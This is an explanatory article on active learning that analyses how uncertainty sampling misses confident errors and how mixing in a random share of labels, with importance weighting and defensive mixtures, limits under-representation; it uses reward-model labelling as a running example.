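# Mixing random samples into uncertainty-based selection of items to label

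## What goes wrong when only the most uncertain items are labelled?

In active learning, a machine learning program chooses which examples people label for it. This suits problems where raw data are cheap and labels are expensive. For example, a company may hold hundreds of thousands of news stories or chatbot answers but be able to pay people to read only a few thousand. The unlabelled items are the pool, of size N, and the number the company can afford to have labelled is the label budget, n.

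Most methods follow the loop described in Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*. People first label a small random set of items, called the seed set. The program trains a model on those labels, applies it to the rest of the pool, and sends labellers the items that look most useful. It then retrains on everything labelled so far and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

Uncertainty sampling is one of the earliest and simplest rules for deciding which items look useful. It picks those on which the current model is least sure of its prediction. There are several ways to measure this:

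- Least confidence picks the items whose most probable label has the lowest probability.
- Margin picks the items with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels.
- Entropy picks the items whose predicted probabilities spread most evenly over all the possible labels.
- Committee disagreement uses several models trained on the same labels and picks the items on which their predictions differ most.

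When there are only two possible labels, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank items in the same order, starting with those whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50–50.

### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs. Chatbot developers use one as a stand-in for human raters. People judge a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual form, in which an item is a prompt with two responses and the label records which response a person prefers. If the model gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers response 1 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 4.6 points gives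 99%.

For mathematics and other multi-step reasoning, developers also train process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. Here an item is a whole solution, split into steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes PRM800K, a data set in which people marked each step as correct or incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reduces the label to the position of the first wrong step, because it can be unclear what "correct" means for later steps.

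Preference labels are expensive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that in medical assistance, each one may take expert knowledge and careful judgement. Statistical theory seems to favour labelling uncertain items. If p is the probability that a person prefers response 1, the information a comparison adds about the reward model is proportional to p(1 − p), so Liu and colleagues count comparisons with a nearly certain outcome as uninformative. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

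Nobody knows p, so the program has to use the model's current estimate of it. Suppose the model gives response 1 a 99% chance, while people would in fact prefer it only 20% of the time. The program then values this comparison at 0.01, when the true figure is 0.16. Because the value is calculated from the model's mistaken estimate, the comparison stays at the back of the queue for labelling.

### How confidence hides mistakes

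Uncertainty sampling does not select confident errors, which are items that the model gets wrong with high confidence. It ranks items only by how confident the model is, so it cannot distinguish a confident error from an item that the model confidently gets right. This creates a feedback loop, because the model's confidence determines which items people label, and those labels train the model used for the next selection. In a region where the model is confident and wrong, no new labels arrive to lower its confidence, so the region is passed over again in the next round.

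As labelling continues, the labelled items look less and less like the pool, a difference called sampling bias. Some of this bias is unavoidable because, as van Tulder and Loog (2022) argue in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, every active strategy saves labels by undersampling some areas. The bias does harm when the model is wrong about an undersampled area.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but more severe loop. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, using each model's own majority answer in place of the correct one. Performance rose at first and then collapsed, after the majority answers had become steadily less accurate. When the researchers masked out the wrong answers, training stayed stable. This is only an analogy, because those models supplied their own labels. In uncertainty sampling, people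 supply every label and the model influences only which items they label. A model's wrong belief then survives because nobody checks it, but it does not enter the training data as a label.

### Four groups on a line

Even this milder loop can permanently harm the model. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The items are points on a line, in four groups, and each point is labelled plus or minus. The model is a single threshold that predicts minus for every point to its left and plus for every point to its right. The table lists the groups from left to right, with labels that reproduce the paper's error rates.

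| Group | Share of the pool | True labels | Error at the learner's final threshold | Error at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | all minus | 0 | 0 |
| Inner left | 5% | all plus | 5% | 0 |
| Centre | 5% | left half minus, right half plus | 0 | 2.5% |
| Far right | 45% | all plus | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The trouble starts with the randomly chosen seed set. The two outer groups hold 90% of the items, so the chance that five seed labels all come from those groups is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the learner has minuses from the far left and pluses from the far right, and it places its threshold roughly midway between them, inside the centre group.

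The most uncertain item is the one nearest the threshold, so the first query falls in the centre group. A minus label moves the threshold slightly to the right, and a plus label moves it slightly to the left. Either way, the threshold stays inside the centre group, so every later query falls there too. The threshold converges on the midpoint of the group, where the labels change from minus to plus.

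At that point the model classifies every labelled item correctly. But it predicts minus for the whole inner-left group, which lies far from the threshold and consists entirely of pluses, so its error on the pool is 5%. A threshold between the far-left and inner-left groups would misclassify only the left half of the centre group, for an error of 2.5%. A learner that chose items to label at random would eventually find this better threshold, because one label in twenty would come from the inner-left group.

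Statisticians call a learning method consistent if, as the number of labels grows without limit, its error approaches the lowest that its type of model can reach. Uncertainty sampling is not consistent. More generally, *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) states that some active learners may miss the best predictor even with an infinite labelling budget. That paper uses importance weights to fix the problem, and other modified rules have also been proved consistent, such as the one for linear models in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021). A real pool is finite, so the learner would eventually leave the centre group, but only after labelling every item in it, which would take about 5,000 labels in a pool of 100,000.

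No single threshold can classify all four groups correctly, but a more flexible model does not remove the problem. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) gives a variant with three clusters in a row, where the two outer clusters share a label and the middle one has the other. A model with two boundaries could separate them perfectly. But if the seed set contains items only from the left and middle clusters, the learner refines only the boundary between those two. It assigns the right-hand cluster to the wrong class and never requests labels for it, so it does not add the second boundary. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in data with many dimensions, because there are more places where such a group could be missed.

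In the four-group example, it would help to judge confidence by every threshold that still fits the labels instead of by the single best one. After the seed set is labelled, any threshold between the two outer groups fits. Those thresholds disagree about the inner-left group, so a learner that kept track of all of them would query it. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that listing all the candidates is computationally intractable for most models of practical interest. A committee of a few models is a rough substitute, but it leads the learner to query a region only if its members happen to disagree there.

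### Missed clusters in text

Researchers in text classification found the same failure in real document collections. *DEUCE* (2025), a paper on choosing the first documents to label for a text classifier, credits the discovery to Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), who called it the missed cluster effect in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*. The documents in a category fall into several clusters, but the learner settles on a boundary around the clusters it has already found and misses the others.

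A year later, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, by the same three researchers (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), reported that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection lay in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. In one category, coded GVIO, a classifier trained on all the labelled examples found 77% of the relevant documents, while one trained through 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling found 54%. Of the documents the second classifier selected, 83% were relevant, so someone who checked only those would have seen little wrong. Low recall can have other causes, but the researchers looked further by searching the unlabelled documents for words typical of the labelled set. They found relevant documents at about 15 times the rate in the pool, and the classifier had rejected most of them.

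Tomanek and colleagues measured the misplaced confidence directly in a learner trained to find names in text. To provoke the effect, they built a corpus with a common class (names of cancers) and a class about nine times rarer (names of people). They started one run from 20 sentences that contained no names of either kind. The learner then passed over the rare class for more than 4,000 words of labelling, at 200 words a round. Its average margin on the unlabelled names of people was high, but its predictions for them were wrong. Eventually it happened to select a few of these names because it mistook them for doubtful members of the common class. Their labels lowered its confidence on similar words, which led to more such queries, and performance on the rare class then rose steeply. If the budget had run out earlier, the classifier would have been respectable on the common class but useless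 on the rare one.

The corpus was artificial, and the effect was weaker in the two natural corpora the team tried. When the learner picked single words, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on the rare class from every type of seed set, on average over ten runs. Random selection did worse because fewer than one word in a hundred belonged to that class, so it seldom picked one. When the learner picked whole sentences, random selection did better unless the seed set was rich in the rare class.

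The problem also occurs with data other than text. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) reports consistently poor results for margin sampling with a classifier that spreads labels between similar items. The paper suggests this is because only a few clusters contain any labels in the early rounds, so the classifier's boundaries are too poor to guide the choice of queries.

### Why people use it anyway

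These problems matter because uncertainty sampling often works very well. Lewis and Catlett (1994) gave the classic demonstration in *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning*. They used 319,463 titles of Associated Press stories and ten subject categories, such as Burma, bonds and the Nielsen television ratings, each covering between one title in 200 and one in 1,500. For each category, they started with three titles known to belong to it and added 996 more by uncertainty sampling, four at a time. They then trained a set of decision rules on these 999 titles and compared it with rules trained on about 10,000 titles, made up of the same three plus randomly chosen ones.

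The smaller sets gave a lower error rate than the larger random sets in eight of the ten categories, and about the same rate in a ninth, where neither set produced a useful classifier. The random sets were clearly better only for stories about the American vice-president Dan Quayle. They usually did worse because most of the labelling effort goes on titles that are obviously about something else. For example, 10,000 random titles contain only about 15 on bonds.

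The experiment's conditions favoured uncertainty sampling. The learner was given three titles to start with, so it did not have to find a first example, which Lewis and Catlett expected would otherwise take a long stretch of nearly random sampling. The subjects were also narrow, so they probably formed few clusters, and Velipasaoglu and colleagues expect uncertainty sampling to do well when the relevant documents form a single cluster. Even so, the uncertain titles contained far too many members of the rare category, and the researchers had to compensate by making the rule-learning program penalise false alarms more heavily than misses.

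Later results are also mixed. On 15 two-class data sets, Flesher-Clark (2022) found in *Skewed Selective Acquisition* that rules such as uncertainty sampling distorted the class proportions most but also produced the best classifiers. Three methods designed to reduce the bias generally did worse, so a skewed labelled set does not prove that the model is bad. But uncertain items are not always more useful to label than random ones. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) includes a case with two heavily overlapping classes, in which uncertainty sampling needed about as many labels as random sampling to reach the same error.

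Practitioners lack a way to tell a harmless bias from a harmful one during labelling, because uncertainty sampling does not collect the labels that would show the difference. Schütze and colleagues gave evidence that no general and efficient method exists for reducing the bias and recognising which classes a model has learned. This problem is more worrying for a reward model than for a news classifier. Training a chatbot against a reward model pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highly, and Liu and colleagues explain that this can concentrate its responses where the reward model overrates them. A confident error that affects few items in the pool may then affect many of the chatbot's answers.

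The common remedy is to reserve a fraction λ of the label budget, the random share, for items drawn uniformly at random from the pool, and to choose the rest by uncertainty sampling. With a budget of 10,000 labels and λ = 0.2, people label 2,000 random items and 8,000 uncertain ones. The random items can come from any region of the pool, however confident the model is there.

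## What does a random share add to the labelled set?

A developer can mix random items with uncertain ones in four main ways. The table shows each for a budget of 2,000 labels, used in 20 rounds of 100, with a random share of λ = 0.1.

| Method | How it works | Random items in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | Every batch has the same number of places for random items | 10 in each round |
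| Coin flip | Before each query, a weighted coin decides between a random item and the most uncertain one | About 10 in each round, usually between 4 and 16 |
| Random first batch | All the random items come first, and every later item is an uncertain one | 100 in each of rounds 1 and 2 |
| Random rounds | At regular intervals, a whole round consists of random items | 100 in each of rounds 1 and 11 |

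OpenAI used something close to a fixed quota for its moderation system, which screens text for unwanted content such as hate speech. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes three parallel channels for selecting items from a large random sample of real traffic. The first took items at random, so that part of the labelled data would resemble the traffic. The second took random items from those that the current model scored above a threshold for some kind of unwanted content, and the third took items with scores closest to 0.5. A quota can also be much larger than a tenth. In *Active learning using region-based sampling*, Dasgupta and Freund (2023) label one random "background" item for every item they target, so λ = 0.5.

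Researchers call the coin flip epsilon-greedy, a name from reinforcement learning, where ε is the probability of trying a random action. Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets*, use it to fill each place in a batch. Their parameter p is the probability of picking an uncertain item, so p = 0.8 means λ = 0.2. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that adding the coin flip to any fixed selection rule gives every item some chance of being labelled. The coin flip also suits data that arrive one item at a time. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes a version that splits the incoming stream at random, chooses items to label by uncertainty in one part and at random in the other, and trains on both. The drawback is that the share of random items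 varies widely between small batches. With λ = 0.05 and batches of 30, about one batch in five contains no random item.

A random first batch is a large seed set. If the pool never changes, 200 random items cover it equally well whether they are labelled first or last, and labelling them early leaves more of the budget for following up on what they reveal. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) describes a special case in which the coin flip and the random first batch are equivalent. In that case, the learner measures uncertainty by distance from the true boundary instead of the current model's boundary. New labels cannot change the ranking of the items, so it doesn't matter when the random ones are labelled.

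However, a random first batch cannot include data that arrive later. Suppose spammers invent a new kind of message after round 2, and the filter confidently lets it through. Uncertainty sampling skips these messages because the filter is confident about them, and no random picks remain to catch them. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues warn in *Active learning with drifting streaming data* that a model may fail to adapt when the data change far from its decision boundary. Reward models face the same problem, because each round of training changes the chatbot's responses. A fixed quota or a coin flip keeps adding random picks from the new data.

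Random rounds are simple to organise but leave gaps. In the example, random sampling would miss a change just after round 1 for nine rounds. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) describes a system by Xu and colleagues that leaves shorter gaps by alternating between a random and an uncertainty-based strategy. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) argues for using one pure strategy at a time, with a test at each step to find the most effective. The aim there is the best overall accuracy, so random sampling used to guard against a rare failure could be worth keeping even if that test never selected it.

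### A limit on under-representation

All four methods produce a labelled set that is a mixture of two distributions:

q = λp + (1 − λ)u

Here p, u and q are the distributions of the pool, the items that uncertainty sampling selects, and the labelled items. For any region A, p(A), u(A) and q(A) are the fractions of each that lie in A. Since u(A) cannot be negative, q(A) is at least λp(A), so no region is under-represented among the labels by more than a factor of 1/λ. This factor is 10 at λ = 0.1, 5 at λ = 0.2 and 2 at λ = 0.5, and there is no limit without a random share.

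For example, if a region holds 1% of the pool and uncertainty sampling never selects from it, purely random sampling would give it about 20 of the 2,000 labels. With λ = 0.1, it would get about two.

This limit holds for every region at once, including regions nobody has thought of, however badly uncertainty sampling behaves. But it holds only on average, so a particular set of 200 random items may contain none from a given region. It applies to the pool at the time of the random draws, so a random first batch doesn't protect regions that appear later. It also doesn't usefully restrict over-representation, since one small region can still receive 90% of the labels.

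Later processing can also loosen the limit. In OpenAI's moderation system, the developers combined the items from all three channels and then set sampling weights in proportion to the square root of the sample count, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only ten times the weight.

### Sampling in proportion to uncertainty

Some methods involve chance but have no random share. The best known selects each item with a probability proportional to the model's uncertainty about it. This may not replace a random share, because although every item with a non-zero score can be selected, one that the model confidently gets wrong may have only a tiny chance.

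*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes a version for two labels that scores an item as twice the probability of its less likely label. The score is 1 at 50–50, 0.02 at 99% confidence and 0.002 at 99.9%. Suppose a pool of 100,000 items has an average score of 0.2 and the budget is 2,000 labels. An item at 50–50 then has a 10% chance of selection, and an item at 99.9% has a 0.02% chance. The expected number of labels in a region of 1,000 items, all at 99.9%, is 0.2. A random share of λ = 0.1 would contribute an expected two. In this example, the score and the random share give an item the same chance of selection when the model is 99% confident, and the random share gives it a better chance at any higher confidence.

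*On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019) gives a formula for the number of draws needed to reach a region of confident errors when entropy is the score. The result depends on adjusting the predictions so that every label's probability stays above a minimum. With two labels and a minimum of 1%, entropy ranges from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit, so a region receives at least 8% of the labels that random sampling would give it, the same protection as λ = 0.08. Without the minimum, an item the model is completely certain about has zero entropy and cannot be selected.

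Sampling in proportion to uncertainty can still do well in practice. Jethava compared it with a 5% epsilon-greedy rule on 22 data sets, starting each time from 100 labels with artificially balanced classes. On a forest-cover data set, it reached 69% accuracy and epsilon-greedy reached 60%. It also did better on three other difficult data sets. Epsilon-greedy was ahead on the remaining 18, but never by more than 1.4 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty probably does well on hard problems because the model is unsure about much of the pool, which makes the sampling nearly random. The method offers the least protection where a model is very confident, which is also where confident errors are hardest to find.

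Other rules differ in how likely they are to pick items the model is confident about. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, studied several, mainly to keep near-duplicates from filling a batch. Their "power" rule is designed to avoid items with scores near zero. Their "softmax" rule picks an item with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the score and β controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. With two labels and entropy as the score, the most uncertain item is at most twice as likely to be picked as the most certain one when β = 1, but up to about 1,000 times as likely when β = 10. Depending on β, the softmax rule can therefore be almost uniform sampling or almost pure uncertainty sampling.

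The randomness in *AFT*, a system for medical images (Zhou, Shin and colleagues, 2018), does not reach the model's confident errors. To choose 100 images, AFT samples from the 500 with the highest scores, so an image ranked lower cannot be selected, however wrong the model is about it.

Developers can combine a graded rule with a random share. In a simulation, Ma and Candès looked for the mixture that gave the most precise estimate of an odds ratio. When they started from sampling in proportion to uncertainty, the median best weight on uniform sampling was 0.75. That figure does not carry over to λ, because they were estimating a quantity rather than training a model, but it does show that sampling in proportion to uncertainty can make the probability of selecting some items far too low.

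### The chance of reaching a region

A random share helps with a neglected region only if at least one random item falls in it. If the region holds a fraction β of the pool and there are m random labels, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − β)^m. With n = 2,000 and λ = 0.1, m is 200. The chance is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, for a region holding 1% of the pool, but only 18% for a region holding 0.1%.

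| Region's share of the pool | 200 random labels (λ = 0.1) | 400 (λ = 0.2) | 1,000 (λ = 0.5) | Random labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 87% | 99% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 33% | 63% | 2,995 |

The last column uses the rule that a 95% chance of reaching a region takes about 3/β random labels. For a region of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 labels, more than the example's entire budget of 2,000. Spending that whole budget on random items would reach the region only 86% of the time.

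Whether random sampling finds a small region of the pool depends on the number of random labels, not on their share of the budget. A 1% share of a 300,000-label budget gives 3,000 random labels, which is enough to find a region that makes up 0.1% of the pool, but a 50% share of a 2,000-label budget gives only 1,000, which is too few. The pool's size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the budget.

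These figures are for one region. If a pool has ten neglected regions, each holding 1% of the items, then 200 random labels will miss one or two of them on average.

### How one label can open up a region

A single random label in a region can lead uncertainty sampling to select dozens more items there. Suppose a reward model is confident that people prefer long answers to medical questions, and it is wrong. Random sampling sends one such comparison to a labeller, who prefers the shorter answer. After retraining, the model is less confident about similar comparisons, so they move up the uncertainty ranking and some go to labellers in the next round. The name-finding learner that Tomanek and colleagues studied recovered by the same process, although its first labels on the neglected class came from a lucky mistake.

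Kazerouni and colleagues illustrate the process with a drawing of points in which the rare class forms two clusters. The learner starts with eight labels, all far from one of the clusters, and makes four queries a round. When all four go to the most uncertain points, it misses that cluster. When two go to the least explored areas, it soon finds a point in the cluster. A new uncertain area forms around that point, and uncertainty sampling then finds more of the cluster. Uniformly random queries would probably take longer than these exploring queries to find the first point, but the process after that would be the same.

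This process depends on the label changing the model's predictions for similar items. For the calculation, Jethava assumes that a single hit is enough to correct the whole pocket. A small model that has seen few labels may well behave like that. Kirsch and colleagues give evidence against the assumption, which they say researchers often make, that one more label rarely changes a deep network much. They trained a digit classifier on 20 images and found that its ranking of the unlabelled images changed steadily as they added labels.

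A single label has less effect when there are thousands of others. Farquhar and colleagues observe that in large neural networks, a training example mostly affects predictions close to it. The network may memorise one surprising label and stay confident about the rest of the region. A simple model can fail for the opposite reason, because it fits all the labelled data with the same few parameters. In the four-group example, a budget of 2,000 labels with λ = 0.1 gives the neglected group about ten. Moving the threshold to classify those ten correctly would misclassify around 900 labelled points in the centre group, so the learner keeps the worse threshold unless it weights the labels.

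A developer can check whether labels on random items are changing the model. *Exponentiated Gradient Exploration for Active Learning* (Bouneffouf, 2014) describes a method by Osugi, Kim and Scott that measures how much the classifier changes after it learns from a random item, and explores more if the change is large. However, a small change can mean either that the model already predicted the label correctly or that it failed to learn from a label that should have changed its predictions. Comparing the label with the model's earlier prediction would distinguish these cases.

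Noisy labels make the model's errors harder to find in a random sample. Suppose labellers get 10% of items wrong, and the model is wrong only in one region holding 1% of the pool. Of 200 random labels, about 20 will contradict the model because the labeller was wrong, and about two because the model was wrong. Following up these disagreements would mostly use labels on regions that the model already handles well.

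Dasgupta and Freund therefore judge a region only after collecting several labels from it. The number they need grows as 1/γ², where γ is the smallest difference the learner has to detect between the probabilities of the two labels. If people prefer the shorter answer 80% of the time, the difference is 0.6 and 1/γ² is about 3. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the difference is 0.2 and 1/γ² is 25. Their proof requires hundreds of times more labels than 1/γ². Random sampling alone rarely supplies enough labels in a small region. With 200 random labels, a region containing 1% of the items has a 60% chance of receiving at least two, but only a 5% chance of receiving five or more. So when labels are noisy, the random share can give reason to suspect a problem in a small region, but confirming it usually takes targeted labels.

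### What random items cannot fix

Uniform sampling selects items regardless of how serious a mistake on them would be. If one chatbot answer in 100,000 gives dangerous instructions, 200 random labels have a 0.2% chance of including one. Even in a data set that Kazerouni and colleagues built, where 0.5% of items belonged to the class of interest, 200 random labels would contain only about one such item. Developers therefore have to search deliberately for rare and severe cases. OpenAI's channel for items with high scores did this for unwanted content, but it could find only content that the model already scored as likely to be unwanted. A dangerous answer that the model confidently scored as harmless would have to come from the random channel, which would almost never pick it.

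Random selection also does not correct labelling errors. A developer can reduce occasional slips by having several people label the same item and taking the majority answer, but a bias that most labellers share is harder to remove. If most labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the labels on the random items will reflect that preference too, and a reward model will learn it more thoroughly from a larger sample.

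Random sampling can select only items that are in the pool. If the pool has no items from a region A, p(A) is zero, and the limit on under-representation guarantees nothing for A at any value of λ. For example, random sampling won't find errors in Swahili if the pool has only English conversations, or recent changes in a chatbot's behaviour if the pool has only last year's responses. The remedy is to add new items to the pool, as OpenAI did by drawing its moderation data from current traffic.

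## Do the labels have to be reweighted?

Adding random items does not make the labelled set representative. With λ = 0.1, nine in ten labels still come from the items the model is least sure about, and training that counts every label equally will mostly fit those. Importance weighting corrects the imbalance by counting some labels more than others. This matters a great deal for simple models and for any estimate of the error on the pool, but much less for a large neural network that can fit all its labels.

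### What an importance weight does

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 items. A developer labels the 100 most uncertain items and gives each of the other 900 a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, so about 90 of them get labels. Each of those 90 stands for itself and nine unlabelled items, so it should count ten times, while each of the 100 uncertain items counts once. The total is 100 + 90 × 10 = 1,000, the size of the pool. An item's importance weight is therefore one divided by its query probability, the chance that it goes to a labeller.

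With these weights, the total loss on the labelled items equals, on average, the total loss on the whole pool. Let ℓ be the model's loss on an item, for example 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p be the item's query probability. The item adds ℓ/p to the weighted total if it gets a label and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected contribution is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, the same as if people labelled the whole pool. This holds for any query probabilities, as long as the developer knows them and none of them is zero.

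Pure uncertainty sampling fails the last condition. It takes only the top-ranked items, so every other item has a query probability of zero, and one divided by zero is undefined. Farquhar and colleagues calculate that the weighted estimate falls short by exactly the ignored items' contribution to the average loss. If the model is wrong about an ignored region that holds 3% of the pool, the estimate leaves out three percentage points of error. Choosing a share of the items at random solves this by giving every item some chance of being labeled.

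A very small chance of being sampled causes a different problem, high variance. Pydi and Lokhande (2019) show in *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* that an item sampled with probability p adds ℓ²(1/p − 1) to the variance of the weighted total. For an item the model gets wrong, this is 9 when p is 0.1, 499 when p is 0.002, and about 50,000 when p is 0.00002. Most samples miss the last item, and the rare sample that includes it counts it 50,000 times. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture series *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can have infinite variance in the worst cases. For the same reason, the simplest guarantee that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove assumes that no query probability falls below a fixed minimum.

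Pydi and Lokhande also derive the best query probabilities for a developer who plans to use weights. Because the losses are unknown before labelling, they assume the worst case, in which the model is wrong about every item. For squared error, the best probability is then proportional to 1 + |s|, where s is the model's score and its sign is the predicted label. This favours the items the model is most confident about, the reverse of uncertainty sampling, because a confident error has the largest loss. If scores run from −1 to 1, the most confident item is only twice as likely to be labelled as the least confident one, so the rule stays close to uniform sampling. The assumption is very pessimistic, since models are usually right when they are confident.

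### Defensive mixtures

Statisticians had the same problem in computer simulation. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, describes an electricity company deciding how much oil to store for the winter. Only about three simulated winters in a thousand ended in a shortage, so ordinary simulation gave little information about what shortages would cost. Hesterberg simulated winters from a distribution that made shortages common, and weighted the results to correct for this. The risk was that this distribution would make some ordinary winters extremely rare, giving them enormous weights.

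The solution was to draw a share λ of the winters from the ordinary distribution, an approach Hesterberg calls a defensive mixture. With λ = 0.5, it needed only 1/238 as many simulated winters as ordinary simulation to estimate the expected shortage cost with the same precision. Its estimates of average oil stocks were about as precise as those from ordinary simulation. Without the ordinary winters, the method would have needed 20 times as many winters as ordinary simulation to estimate such quantities equally precisely.

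A smaller test shows how λ affects the results. Hesterberg took 40 draws to estimate the mean of a bell curve and the chance of a value above its 99th percentile. The targeted draws came from a similar curve centred on that percentile. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate.

| Source of the 40 draws | Chance of an extreme value (squared percentage points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 2.475 | 0.025 |
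| Half ordinary (λ = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.031 |
| One tenth ordinary (λ = 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| All targeted | 0.068 | 16.4 |

When all draws are targeted, the error in the estimated mean is about 650 times as large as with ordinary draws. Making a tenth of the draws ordinary cuts this to about four times as large, and makes the estimate of the extreme value only slightly worse. Hesterberg generally sets the share of ordinary draws, λ, between 0.1 and 0.5, and uses larger values when the targeted distribution may be a poor choice.

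In active learning, the pool is the ordinary distribution, uncertainty sampling supplies the targeted draws, and λ is the random share. The random draws alone give each item a chance of at least λ/N of being picked on each draw, compared with 1/N under uniform sampling. If the developer scales the weights to average 1, an item's weight is 1/N divided by its actual chance, so it cannot exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg proves that the variance of a weighted average is then at most about 1/λ times the variance from the same number of ordinary draws. With λ = 0.1, a weighted estimate from 2,000 labels is at least about as precise as one from 200 random labels.

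That limits the damage from bad targeting, but He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, point out that a defensive mixture's variance may be much larger than that of the best targeted distribution. They build on a remedy from Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, which uses control variates, quantities whose true average is already known. For example, the developer can count what fraction of the pool lies in the uncertain region without any labels. If that fraction is too high in the weighted sample, the developer can adjust the estimated error to compensate.

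With the best such adjustment, the estimate is at least as precise as one made from either source's draws alone. For 1,800 targeted labels and 200 random ones, this guarantees at least the precision of the 200 random labels, but not that of 2,000 random labels. The guarantee covers only estimating an average, so a model trained on the mixture may not match one trained on 2,000 random labels.

He and Owen also show that if each of two sources must supply at least 5% of the draws, the variance is at most about 6% higher than with the best possible mixture.

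Two of Hesterberg's practical rules carry over to labelling. First, drawing a fixed number of items from each source gives more precise estimates than choosing the source at random for each item, although the gain was under 1% with the best estimator in the oil problem. Second, an item's weight depends on its total chance of selection, whichever source supplied it, so a randomly drawn item in the uncertain region gets the same small weight as its neighbours there.

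### What the weights cost

For example, a developer with a pool of 100,000 items and a budget of 2,000 labels might label the 1,800 top-ranked items and 200 chosen at random from the other 98,200. The top-ranked items are certain to be labeled, so each has a weight of 1. Each of the others has a 200/98,200 chance of being labeled, or about 0.2%, so its weight is 491. Scaling the weights to average 1 gives 0.02 and 9.82, just under the limit of 1/λ = 10.

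Such unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few labels decide most of the result. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted random labels that would give the same precision. The usual formula is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

(1,800 × 1 + 200 × 491)² / (1,800 × 1² + 200 × 491²) ≈ 207

The 1,800 uncertain labels raise the effective sample size by only seven, because they represent just 1.8% of the pool.

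The same formula gives a general minimum for the effective sample size. Weights that average 1 add up to n, and none exceeds 1/λ, so the sum of their squares is at most n/λ. The effective sample size is therefore at least n² ÷ (n/λ) = λn, the number of random labels.

This figure can be too pessimistic, because the formula ignores where the model's errors are. If all the errors were among the 1,800 top-ranked items, the weighted estimate of the pool error would be exact, since people have labelled all of those items. In Hesterberg's bell-curve test, the mixture with λ = 0.1 estimated the chance of an extreme value 33 times as efficiently as ordinary sampling, because the targeted draws fell in the region that determined the answer. But uncertainty sampling can't be relied on to find errors the model makes with confidence, so λn is the safer figure for planning.

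### How the worse model can win

In the four-group example, about ten random labels were too few to correct the threshold without weights. Weights can also change which of two candidate models, f and g, the training program chooses. Suppose the current model is uncertain about a region that holds 5% of the pool, and uncertainty sampling takes all its items from that region. With 2,000 labels and λ = 0.1, the region gets 1,800 targeted labels and about 10 of the 200 random ones, which leaves about 190 for the rest of the pool.

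| | Error in the uncertain region | Error elsewhere | Error on the pool | Unweighted error on the labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model f | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.5% |
| Model g | 30% | 1% | 2.45% | 27.2% |

Model g makes about half as many errors on the pool, but f makes fewer on the labelled set, so unweighted training selects f. The random labels show that g is better outside the uncertain region, but there are too few of them to outweigh the 1,810 labels inside it. Unweighted training would select g only if the random share exceeded 81%.

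Weighting the labels reverses the choice, so that model g is selected over model f. A label in the uncertain region gets a weight of 0.05/0.905, or about 0.055, and a label elsewhere gets 0.95/0.095 = 10. Model f makes about 362 errors in the region and 7.6 elsewhere, for a weighted total of 20 + 76 = 96 out of 2,000, or 4.8%. Model g makes about 543 errors in the region and 1.9 elsewhere, for a weighted total of 30 + 19 = 49, or 2.45%. Both percentages match the models' true error rates.

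The weighted comparison is right on average, but it depends on only about eight mistakes for f and two for g, each counted ten times. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the comparison would still favour f by chance in about 6% of samples. With 2,000 random labels, that would almost never happen.

### When a flexible model can do without weights

Weights matter here because neither f nor g is better in both regions. A third model, h, could match f in the uncertain region, with 20% errors, and g elsewhere, with 1%. Its error would be 1.95% on the pool and 18.2% on the labelled set, so it would beat both f and g with or without weights.

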